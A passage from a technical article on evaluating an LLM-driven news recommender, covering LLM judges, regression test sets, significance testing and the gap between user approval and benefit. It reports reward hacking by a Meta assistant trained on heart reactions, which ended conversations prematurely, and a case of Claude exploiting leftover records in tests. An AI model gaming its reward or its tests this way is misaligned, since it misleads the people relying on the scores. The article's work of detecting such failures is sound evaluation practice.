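The fairer tests on KuaiRec and Coat are harder to pass. Que and colleagues also used them to assess ordinary logs. The table shows τ between the ranking from those tests and each of two alternative rankings.

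| Data and score | Ordinary held-out records | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec videos, NDCG@20 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| KuaiRec videos, recall@20 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Coat, NDCG@3 | −0.57 | 0.64 |
| Coat, recall@3 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Coat, recall@10 | −0.07 | 0.21 |

The judge beat the ordinary records every time, which is a strong argument for using one when the alternative is a biased log. But it still put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order in the first row and about 40 per cent in the last. On KuaiRec, the correct answers were also based on behaviour, since a video counted as liked if the person had watched it at least twice.

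The reliability of the rankings also depends on the choice of score. Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, compared three language models with four legal experts on searches of Brazilian regulations. Agreement on single documents was only fair to moderate. With NDCG, the ranking of 15 search systems often had a τ above 0.90, but precision and recall gave less reliable rankings. Searching regulations involves much less personal taste than choosing a morning's news, so the high values may not carry over to news.

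A high τ across many recommenders is also weak evidence that a judge can rank two similar ones correctly. Otero and Parapar's set ranged from random picks to carefully tuned models, and almost any judge could rank a tuned model above random picks. The briefing's engineers will more often compare a prompt with the same prompt plus one sentence. The τ values from these studies don't show that a judge can detect a difference that small.

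### Leniency, order and wording

Untrained judges tend to approve too much. In the podcast study, 17 per cent of all episodes were approved by the judge but not by the listener. Que and colleagues countered this by telling their judge to reject every item unless the evidence was undeniable. When they removed that instruction, τ on one NDCG test fell from 0.57 to 0.29, although it rose slightly on the matching recall test. A strict prompt is therefore worth trying, but engineers have to test it with the score they intend to use.

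A language model comparing two lists may favour one because of its position. Liu and colleagues at Amazon ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the lists the second time. The verdict stayed the same for 176 of the 200 customers, and they counted the other 24 as ties. Showing the lists once in random order, as the Spotify researchers did, stops the bias from favouring one recommender on average, but doesn't reveal which verdicts depended on the order.

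Language model judges also produce fewer ties than people do. The Spotify judge marked one tie in 47 comparisons, while the listeners marked eight. An engineer who counts only wins could mistake a series of near-ties for a clear preference.

The judge can also be biased towards items that resemble what the person already has. One of Amazon's two recommenders looked for products with similar descriptions, so it might offer more curling irons to somebody who had just bought one. Two human assessors rated about 18 per cent of its lists as poor, but the judge rated only 10.5 per cent that way. In *As It Was*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that search judges' ratings can drift from what users prefer if they rest only on similarity of meaning or general knowledge. The briefing would still need a separate measure of variety.

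The prompt can bias a judge toward popular items. When Otero and Parapar used a judge to fill in missing film labels, the recommenders' scores became less closely tied to the popularity of their picks when the judge had a written profile. When it had only a list of past ratings, the results were mixed. They suggest that famous titles in the list lead the model to favor other famous films. On a collection of only well-known books, filling in the labels tied NDCG scores more closely to popularity, whichever prompt they used.

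The explanation shown with a recommendation can change how a language model rates the item itself. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models rate film recommendations, varying only the explanation. The models' ratings of the film's quality and fit changed with the explanation. DeepSeek's average ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, while the average for Claude, which varied least, ranged from 1.74 to 2.55.

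The researchers also showed some of the explanations to 216 people. Both the people and the models preferred explanations written without knowledge of the viewer's tastes or the recommender's reasons over a plain statement of the real reason. Engineers testing the briefing's choice of articles should therefore hide the explanations from the judge and check the explanations' facts separately.

### When the judge and the recommender share a model

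If the same language model chooses items for the briefing and judges them, it may make the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose it wrongly treats reviews of expensive bicycles as relevant to anyone who reads about cycling. It will put the reviews in the briefing and then approve them.

A language model used as a judge can rate the worse of two versions higher if it shares assumptions with the model that made the recommendations. Suppose the old version uses a different model from the judge and shows 15 unwanted cards in 100, of which the judge flags 12. The new version uses the same model as the judge and shows 20 unwanted cards in 100, but the judge flags only 5 because the other 15 follow from assumptions it shares. The number of flagged cards falls from 12 to 5, so the new version appears better even though it shows more unwanted cards.

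Wardatzky and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured answers from their own family of models. The size of that effect in recommendation is harder to establish. Otero and Parapar, and Que and colleagues, tested only conventional recommenders, so their τ values do not measure how well a judge ranks systems when it shares a model with one of them.

Soboroff (2024) raises a broader objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, arguing that using a model to write the correct answers limits the performance that can be measured. A new recommender that is better than the judge loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Switching to a judge from another developer may reduce the mistakes that the judge and recommender share, but it doesn't remove this limit, so only labels from people can show that a recommender has become better than its judge.

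The Amazon judge had one such outside check, a four-week A/B test of two recommenders. The judge preferred the one that used records of what customers bought together, and in the test that recommender's click rate was 18.4 per cent higher than the other's. The researchers rightly call this encouraging but not proof, since a judge choosing at random would have had a 50 per cent chance of picking the same recommender.

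### Checking a judge against readers

Before the briefing's engineers rely on a judge, they can measure its errors on their own readers.

1. They set aside some recent thumbs and remove them, and everything later, from the histories and profiles that the judge receives. They use half of these thumbs to choose the prompt and keep the other half for the final test. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a search team that chose its prompt by how well the labels agreed with real searchers' feedback. The resulting judge did substantially better than human assessors who hadn't made the searches themselves.

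2. They collect fresh labels, because the stored thumbs are a biased sample. They ask a random sample of readers to rate randomly chosen cards from both the old and the new version. The readers have to do this themselves. At Amazon, two experienced developers with the same written guidelines gave the same verdict on which list suited a customer only 44.5 per cent of the time.

3. They calculate *t* and *f* separately for each version and each group of readers. Useful groups include people who press often and people who rarely do, new and long-standing readers, and readers with unusual interests. An overall accuracy figure could hide a judge that approves nearly everything for one of these groups.

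4. They swap the order of the lists in any side-by-side comparison, and sometimes slip in a list meant for another reader. Amazon's judge spotted the wrong customer's list 91 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when the prompt gave only the purchase history and asked which list was better. A judge that fails this test isn't using the history properly, though one that passes may still be unable to choose between two reasonable lists.

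5. They repeat the check whenever the judge's model or the recommender changes, and at regular intervals in between. The RecGPT team collects new expert labels at each major update and retrains its judge if agreement has dropped substantially.

The error rates can also correct the judge's scores. If *m* is the share of cards that the judge approves, rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the share that readers like:

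*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Suppose the judge approves 75 per cent of the new version's cards for each of two groups of readers, and *t* is 0.9 for both. For readers who press often, *f* is 0.3, so the estimated share of cards they like is (0.75 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 75 per cent. For readers who rarely press, *f* is 0.6, so the estimate is (0.75 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6), or 50 per cent.

The correction needs many labels. If the second group's *f* comes from 100 disliked cards, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the estimate could range from 25 per cent (if *f* is 0.7) to 63 per cent (if *f* is 0.5). The engineers should therefore collect more labels from those readers before using the judge to compare versions for them.

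## Building an evaluation set that catches regressions

An average score can stay level while the briefing stops doing something a reader depends on. If a new prompt omits the notice of a cancelled flight but improves the other nine cards, precision may even rise. A stored test case that checks for the notice would catch the omission.

### The parts of a test case

A test case has five parts. For the flight, they could look like this:

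| Part | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|
| Stored user state | The reader's profile, thumbs and reading history on a morning last March, with the date and time |
| Candidate items | The 300 items that the service gathered for her that morning, with their full text |
| Required property | The airline's notice is one of the ten cards |
| Grader | A program that looks for the notice's number in the model's output |
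| Pass threshold | Ten runs out of ten |

The stored state has to include everything about the reader that the model reads, or a case may fail because the data changed rather than the version. Each run also has to start from a clean copy. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left over from earlier attempts. In the briefing, leftover records could instead put the model at a disadvantage. If the first run added a line to the profile saying that the reader had seen the notice, the model might reasonably leave the notice out of the second.

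The required property should be specific enough for two people who know the product to reach the same verdict independently, such as "the notice is one of the ten cards" rather than "the list is relevant". The guide also recommends storing a reference answer, a known good output that passes every grader, because graders contain mistakes too. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed such faults and used a less restrictive test setup, it scored 95 per cent.

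Anthropic advises grading what a system produced, not the steps it took, since models often find valid routes that nobody foresaw. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives an example where the steps matter, a test that fails an AI agent if it answers a question about the weather without searching the web. A correct answer could have been a lucky guess. In the flight case, grading the ten cards is enough. If the model is supposed to read an article before explaining why it chose that article, checking the steps could show whether it had read only the headline.

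The threshold allows for chance variation between runs. If a version includes the notice with probability *p*, all ten runs succeed with probability *p*^10. A version that includes the notice nine times in ten has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten runs, and one that includes it 99 times in a hundred has a 90 per cent chance. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that every run succeeds for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time. For a case about taste, such as whether a cycling story appears for a keen cyclist, seven runs out of ten may be enough.

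### Regression sets and other tests

A regression set checks whether a new version still does what the old one did, so the pass rate should be close to 100 per cent and any fall needs an explanation. A test of new abilities starts with a low pass rate. If the engineers want the briefing to merge three reports of one event into a single card, they can write test cases before any version can do it. Once a version passes them reliably, they can move the cases into the regression set, a step Anthropic calls graduation.

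A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, usually public, that people use to compare systems from different developers. It can help a team choose a language model, but it contains no data from the team's readers. A model that scores highest on a benchmark of film ratings may still leave out flight notices.

Live monitoring tracks errors, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and cancelled subscriptions after release. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but only after readers have encountered them. It also covers faults that a stored evaluation set can't. For example, if the retrieval service breaks and supplies yesterday's candidates, every stored case still passes because each one includes its own candidates.

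Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, and a routine change later raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The briefing's engineers could likewise run a few invented readers through the whole live pipeline every morning.

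### Where cases come from

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Early changes tend to have effects large enough for a small set to detect, but a mature product needs more and harder cases.

A thumbs-down becomes a test case only after someone has read it alongside the log. If a reader rejects the third tram story on a page, the test case should limit the page to two cards about the same story rather than ban tram stories. Some thumbs-down, such as one on accurate but unwelcome news about a medicine, shouldn't become test cases at all.

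The second source of test cases is past successes that later versions must repeat. If a reader gave a thumbs-up to a piece about rail fares, the engineers can require later versions to include it when choosing from the same candidates. They shouldn't require the same ten cards in the same order, since another list might be just as good. Someone should also confirm that the old version was right, or the set will preserve that version's mistakes.

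Engineers can also design checks without waiting for readers to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) introduced RecList, a software package for running such behavioural tests on recommenders, because an average score on held-out data doesn't show how a system behaves in particular situations. Another approach, metamorphic testing, suits recommenders because engineers often know that two lists should match without knowing what should be on either. *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2024) altered a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter and compared the new recommendations with the original ones. The alterations included multiplying the ratings, splitting words with stray spaces and adding random words, as in "a banana recommender system".

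An evaluation set drawn only from complaints is lopsided. Users mostly complain about cards that shouldn't have appeared, so most of the cases would check only that something is absent. A version of the recommender that filled all ten places with weather reports would pass nearly all of them. Complaints are also subject to response bias and seldom concern items the recommender left out.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested web search in its Claude assistant. Cases that only check whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore also wrote cases in which the model should answer without searching, such as a question about who founded Apple. For each case in which the briefing should leave out a topic, the engineers can add one in which it should include that topic, such as football for a fan on the morning after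 a cup final.

### Four designed cases for the briefing

The first case checks that a thumbs-down on football reduces football recommendations but not cricket ones. It uses two copies of a cricket fan's stored state, identical except that one contains a thumbs-down on a football card. Both copies get the same candidates, with plenty of stories about each sport, and a program counts the recommended cards for each sport using topic labels that people have checked. Over 20 runs of each copy, the case passes if the thumbs-down cuts football by at least half and cricket by no more than a quarter. The limit on cricket is loose because the count varies between runs, and a limit of 5 per cent would often fail a version that works correctly.

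Two papers each cover half of this case. *SteerEval* (2026) tests whether editing a written profile makes a topic more or less common in the recommendations. Results differed between topics, and the paper excludes 53 topics because the language model had refused or badly misread more than a quarter of the requests. A system that handles football correctly may therefore fail on crime, so the engineers need versions of the case for several topics. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* used two LLM judges to check whether edits to shoppers' profiles left their other preferences intact, and the judges found that they did at least 98 per cent of the time. But the judges read the profiles, not the recommendations. The ranking model can still drop cricket when the profile's cricket preference is unchanged, so the case counts the cards in the briefing.

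The second case requires nearly the same list when the service shuffles the candidates. The engineers generate one reader's morning list ten times with the candidates in a fixed order and ten times with a new order each time. The fixed runs act as a control, because a language model's lists vary even when the order stays the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests how one sentence about a person's age or gender changes the recommendations, and uses three prompts that only reword the instructions as a similar control. The shuffle case could pass if the shuffled lists share at least eight of their ten cards on average, and that average is at most one card lower than the average for the fixed lists.

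The grader has to compare whole lists, because checking only whether candidates near the top of the prompt get chosen more often can miss inconsistent rankings. One method tested by Bito and colleagues made those chances more even but still produced the least consistent rankings. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) achieved almost perfect agreement between rankings when the candidates were shuffled, by changing how the model processes them. A team that rents its model can't make that change, so it has to set its first threshold near what its current version achieves.

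In the third case, a reader with an empty history should get a sensible list. "Sensible" is too vague for a grader, so the engineers replace it with four requirements: the list must cover at least five topics, have no more than three cards on any one topic, include the story an editor chose as the day's main one, and contain no explanation that implies knowledge of the reader, such as "because you follow cycling". A program can check the first three, and an LLM judge can check the last.

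*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that language models favour some social media posts over others even without any information about the user. The share of news and posts about social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among those they rejected. They also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. A new reader's first briefing could therefore be ten long, gloomy articles, each defensible on its own, so the engineers might also require two lighter cards.

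The fourth case requires every card to name an article that exists. If the model returns candidate numbers, a single number that isn't on the list fails the case. The engineers should include readers with short histories, since at least one model in *SRBench* invented more items for them. Even if 100 runs produce 1,000 cards and every article exists, the true rate of invented articles could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

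If the model writes titles instead, the grader is much less reliable. The best matching method Ravikumar tested made 24 mistakes on 201 titles. It accepted 8 that weren't in the catalogue and rejected 16 that were. These errors partly cancel, so the method gives a fair estimate of the overall rate of invented items. But they don't cancel when a single invented title is enough to fail a test case, and 16 false alarms would make such a case useless.

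### From "it feels off" to a test

People often notice a decline before they can say what has changed. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users. Of these, 86 per cent had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers then read 40 public comparisons of models and sorted the remarks by quality, including clarity, mental effort and fit with a person's work.

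If several readers and some of the briefing's staff say that the new version feels off, the engineers can turn that impression into a measurement.

They begin by drawing 80 mornings at random from recent sessions and running both versions on each. Drawing only from mornings that people complained about would make the new version look worse than it is. Reviewers see each pair of lists side by side in random order, without knowing which version made which, because those who have heard the complaints would otherwise tend to find faults in the new version. They say which list they would rather receive and write free notes on what bothers them. They don't get a checklist of faults because nobody yet knows what the faults are.

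Two people then group the notes, give each group a name and a one-sentence definition, and only afterwards find out which version each note was about. The result might look like this:

| Fault | Mornings, old version | Mornings, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more cards about the same event | 5 | 21 |
| The explanation sounds like an advertisement | 6 | 19 |
| Nothing light on the page | 11 | 13 |

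The first two faults could explain the complaints. The third is about equally common in both versions, so it probably doesn't explain them, though it may be worth fixing.

Next, the engineers write a grader for each fault. A program can find cards about the same event by comparing the articles' text, but judging the tone of an explanation takes an LLM. They check both graders against people's verdicts on a fresh sample of mornings, with the same precautions as for any other judge. The fresh sample also gives a fairer count of the faults, because the engineers named them after looking at the first 80 mornings. Finally, they add mornings with these faults to the evaluation set, along with some where two cards about the same event were justified, such as an election result and a guide to what happens next.

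Another way to check an LLM judge is to reverse the criterion while keeping the answer the same, which should always flip the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 health conversations, and the verdict flipped for only 16.8 per cent of the answers from one model and 32.2 per cent of those from another. If a judge approves the same explanation both for sounding like an advertisement and for not sounding like one, it is not applying the criterion.

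The choice of reviewers also matters. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote programming problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, one model's win rate against another rose from 3 to 77 per cent. With a neutral rewording, it was 6 per cent. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if new readers are the ones who say the briefing feels off, reviewers who have used it for two years may see nothing wrong.

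An investigation may also find several small causes instead of one large one. OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its programming assistant had got worse. It found no single large problem and attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

### Criteria that change as people grade

The procedure above puts the definitions after the notes for a good reason. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners built graders with a tool called EvalGen. Most worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, participants gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool selected the graders that best matched their ratings.

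The participants' criteria changed as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. Sometimes people added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another twice graded an output as bad despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

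Participants also meant different things by the same words. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same short program, which checked only for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. Participants rated how well the graders matched their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes anywhere from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

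Nine people working for about an hour, mostly on somebody else's task, can't show how large the drift usually is. But the finding is about how people form standards, so newer language models don't make it obsolete. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) later reported something similar in training, using a method that derives new criteria from comparisons of a model's outputs while the model is learning. The added criteria often required evidence or practicality, and some guarded against answers written to satisfy the list of criteria. The lists people had written beforehand put less emphasis on these concerns.

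Scores are hard to compare over time when a criterion changes. If the rule against too much football changes from "more than three cards" to "more than two", the old recommender's pass rate may fall from 90 to 80 per cent even though the recommender hasn't changed. Engineers should number each version of a definition and, when they change one, regrade the stored outputs of both the old and new recommenders. They should also look at some outputs before writing any rules. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20 first.

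### Whether a three-point drop is real

Suppose the regression set has grown to 400 cases, including some known faults that no version has fixed. The old version passes 352 of them (88 per cent) and the new one passes 340 (85 per cent).

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 322 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 30 |

The evidence lies in the 48 cases whose result changed, of which 30 got worse and 18 got better. If the versions were equally good, a changed case would be as likely to get better as worse, so the 48 results would be like 48 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 30 to 18 would then be. Its usual statistic is

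(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3,

which gives a *p*-value of 0.08. The exact calculation from coin tosses gives 0.11. The three-point drop may therefore be chance.

The loss may also be real. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.4. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided test because engineers looking for a regression only care about losses. That test gives a p-value of 0.056, still just above the customary limit of 0.05.

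The engineers can't answer the question from the totals alone. If 14 cases had got worse and 2 had got better, the pass rates would still be 88 and 85 per cent, but the exact two-sided *p*-value would be 0.004. The engineers therefore have to keep the result of every case as well as the score.

The number of cases needed to detect a drop δ, when a share *d* of the cases change, is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

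With *d* at 12 per cent and δ at 3 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detection requires about 1,040 cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to check public leaderboards. On one with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the count to six. The briefing needs a similar allowance for cases from the same reader if its 400 cases come from only 100 readers.

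Some cases change between runs of the same version. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model twice with identical settings and a temperature of zero, and 1.3 per cent of the results changed. Hardware or software changes that shouldn't affect the answers altered up to 2.8 per cent. In a set of 400, that would be 5 to 11 cases, and a briefing generated with random sampling will have more. If comparing the old version with itself changes 40 cases, most of the 48 changes are probably noise, and repeated runs would help more than debating the *p*-value.

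The number of changed results doesn't measure harm either. In the same research, two ways of making a model run more cheaply each changed about 9 per cent of the results. One caused a drop of 0.79 points that was very unlikely to be chance, and the other caused no detectable loss.

### Groups hidden by the average

Suppose 40 of the 400 cases come from new readers. Of these, 11 got worse and one got better, while among the other 360, 19 got worse and 17 got better. The pass rate fell from 85 to 60 per cent for new readers and hardly changed for everyone else. The exact *p*-value for new readers is 0.006, although the overall result was inconclusive.

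A team that examines enough groups will eventually find one that seems to have got worse, even if only by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent limit by the number of groups. With five groups the limit is 1 per cent, and the new readers' loss is still significant. Kübler and colleagues propose another test, which takes the group with the largest drop relative to its noise and simulates how large that drop would be by chance. For one compressed model, the test on all the data together gave a *p*-value of 0.21, while the test on the largest drop gave 0.014. The second result could still be a false alarm, because the researchers tested many models, but it is a reason to look at the group.

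Most groups will be too small for any statistical test. If only three cases come from church bell-ringers and all three get worse, the one-sided *p*-value is 0.125. Somebody should read those three cases, and the engineers should write more cases for that group.

### When to block a release

The team should settle its rules before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a favourite version to defend. For the briefing, they might be these:

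| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A must-pass case fails, such as the cancelled flight | Block the release |
| A group of readers loses more than chance would explain | Block the release |
| The overall loss could be more than two points | Hold the release, read the changed cases and run more |
| None of these | Release to 5 per cent of readers, wait a week, then extend |

The third rule puts the new version in the example on hold because the loss could be as large as 6.4 points. A rule that blocked only statistically significant drops would allow the release, and a team using it could release almost anything by keeping its evaluation set small. But the third rule requires a large set. Even if the two versions were equally good, a set this noisy would need about 1,850 cases for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a two-point loss.

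Reading the changed cases may settle the matter sooner. If nine of the 30 losses are missed notices from banks and airlines, the engineers have a fault to fix, whatever the *p*-value. If the 30 have nothing in common and most are close calls, chance is a better explanation.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that a harmful change can pass several weeks of testing. On 16 April 2026, after its evaluations had shown no regression, the company added a line to the instructions for its programming assistant, Claude Code, limiting the length of the model's messages. When users complained that the assistant had got worse, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

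Two earlier changes had added to the complaints. One was a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. InfoQ (2026) notes that some of these staff were using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of the assistant's session files to document how its behaviour had changed.

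Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the shared instructions, and tests the effect of each line. It is adding a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. These rules suit the briefing too, because "Prefer local news" is also one line in a shared prompt. A 3 per cent drop would be harder to detect in the briefing than in code, because many of the briefing's cases are matters of taste, while a program either works or doesn't. The idle-session bug also suggests testing a case that few teams would think of, in which a reader comes back after a fortnight away.

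### How a set goes out of date

Cases stop being a fair test once engineers tune the recommender on them. Suppose an engineer tries 40 equally good prompts, and chance moves each score by about one point. The highest score will be about two points above that prompt's true level, and the engineer will choose the prompt because of it. The engineer may also add a sentence to the prompt that fixes one case and no other. The remedy is to keep a second set that engineers run only before a release and don't read. If they have to read a case in it to investigate a failure, they move that case to the tuning set and replace it.

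Readers and news change as well. The cricket fan may have taken up golf, and a case that requires a story about an old tram dispute may test an interest that no reader still has. Storing the articles' text lets the engineers run such a case after the newspaper deletes the page, but it doesn't keep the set representative. Each month they can add cases from recent mornings and review the oldest. Cases about taste should have an expiry date, but one about a cancelled flight can stay because readers will still want such notices even as their tastes change.

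Scores also approach the maximum as models improve. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which the best models rose to more than 80 per cent in about a year. When only the hardest cases remain unsolved, a large improvement in a model can look small in its score. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests didn't include the longer tasks on which the model had improved. A full score is welcome in a regression set, but the team needs harder cases to tell whether a new version is better.

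Cases that always pass still cost money to run. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on a set of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 gave the same result every time. Leaving those out nearly halved the set but kept more than 85 per cent of the changes that two compressed versions of the model later produced. The briefing's engineers could do the same for routine comparisons. They should run the full set before replacing the language model, because cases whose results never changed under the old model may fail under the new one, possibly including the cancelled flight.

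## When users approve and the system still gets worse

Suppose the briefing's engineers train the recommender on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for three months. Readers press thumbs-up more often, and the new version does better in the A/B test and passes the regression set. Most teams would conclude that readers are better off.

This conclusion only requires approval to track benefit most of the time. When it doesn't, the recommender's other training goals, such as accuracy, should keep the rest of its behavior from getting worse. If they don't, the evaluations should show what users have lost before the release. The reasoning goes wrong when approval, the other training goals and the evaluations all fail together, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025.

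The best-documented failures, including that one, come from chat assistants rather than recommenders. A chat assistant replies to what users say, so it can praise their plans or agree with their politics. The briefing picks from articles that other people wrote and adds a line to each. It has fewer chances to flatter, but it can still choose articles that agree with a reader or add a pleasing line to a disappointing article. Approval is a particularly poor guide to what the briefing leaves out.

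### Hearts on a chatbot's messages

Approval and benefit seem to go together to some extent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI assistant. Users give a heart by pressing and holding a message, and do so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the assistant in their second week. Users whose ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still using it. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

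These differences are small. Improving the odds by 8 per cent raises a 50 per cent chance of staying to 52 per cent. People who give hearts may also have already liked the assistant more, although the analysis controlled for how much each person used it on the first day. And people return to many things that do them no good, so staying doesn't show that they benefited.

The researchers then trained a preference model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The model's AUC was 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations.

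The model worked well as an offline test. Meta had already run A/B tests on ten versions of its assistant, none trained on the model's scores. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the model's predicted chance that each answer would get a heart. Across the ten versions, the correlation between that average and the change in hearts from live users was 0.95.

Next they made the score a training target. They trained three versions of a large Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three but giving predicted hearts a different weight in each. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

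| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores are on that model's original scale, a drop of 0.25 is a real but limited loss, equivalent to a predicted chance of about 56 per cent that the untrained version's answer would be preferred.

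People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. As a result, the version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score a model is trained on without raising the quality the score is meant to measure.

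But reward hacking of this kind can't explain most of the gain. If "bye" doubles a message's chance of a heart, then raising its share of messages from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add only about 2 per cent to total hearts, not the 28 per cent observed. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who want a companion may well want a cheerful one, so part of the increase could be a genuine improvement, though the study can't show how much.

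In the briefing, a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback could collect more thumbs-up by describing the same ten articles more cheerfully, without getting any better at choosing articles.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Han and colleagues suggest using the score alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety to decide which versions to release. They caution that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. The caution is well founded, because the version that kept saying goodbye had the highest score of the three.

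The score still predicted hearts after training. It rose by 18 and 33 per cent in the two trained versions, while live hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent, so it overstated the gains but ranked the versions correctly. The training weakened the connection between hearts and helpfulness. The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this because it compares predicted approval with actual approval, and neither measures benefit.

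A high correlation with benefit itself wouldn't have been enough either. Suppose that

score = *B* + *C*,

where *B* is how much an answer benefits the user and *C* is its charm, and that the two vary independently. Engineers made many kinds of change to past versions, so those versions differ more in benefit than in charm. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, the correlation between score and benefit is

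3 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.95.

Now the engineers train on the score. For each prompt the model writes four answers, and training makes the one with the highest score more likely, which is how Meta trained its versions. Four answers from one model to one prompt may hardly differ in benefit, since that depends largely on what the model knows, but they can easily differ in tone. So let the standard deviations be 1 for benefit and 3 for charm. The best of four answers scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.3 points. Benefit supplies a tenth of the variance and therefore a tenth of the gain:

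3.3 = 0.3 from benefit + 2.9 from charm (after rounding).

If each added point of charm takes away more than about 0.11 points of something the score doesn't measure, such as useful follow-up questions, the score rises while the user ends up worse off.

The correlation between user approval and benefit was real among past versions, but those versions differed because of changes engineers had made for other reasons. Training on approval produces new differences, mostly in whatever is easiest to change, and the correlation may not hold for them. Engineers therefore have to check it again on the versions they have trained, using a measure of benefit that played no part in the training.

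A recommender has this problem even if nobody retrains it. Sorting candidates by a preference model's score also selects for high scores, and does so more strongly than picking the best of four. The top ten of 300 candidates score on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If headlines vary more in appeal than articles vary in value, most of the ten recommendations will be articles with appealing headlines.

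### The thumbs reward in ChatGPT

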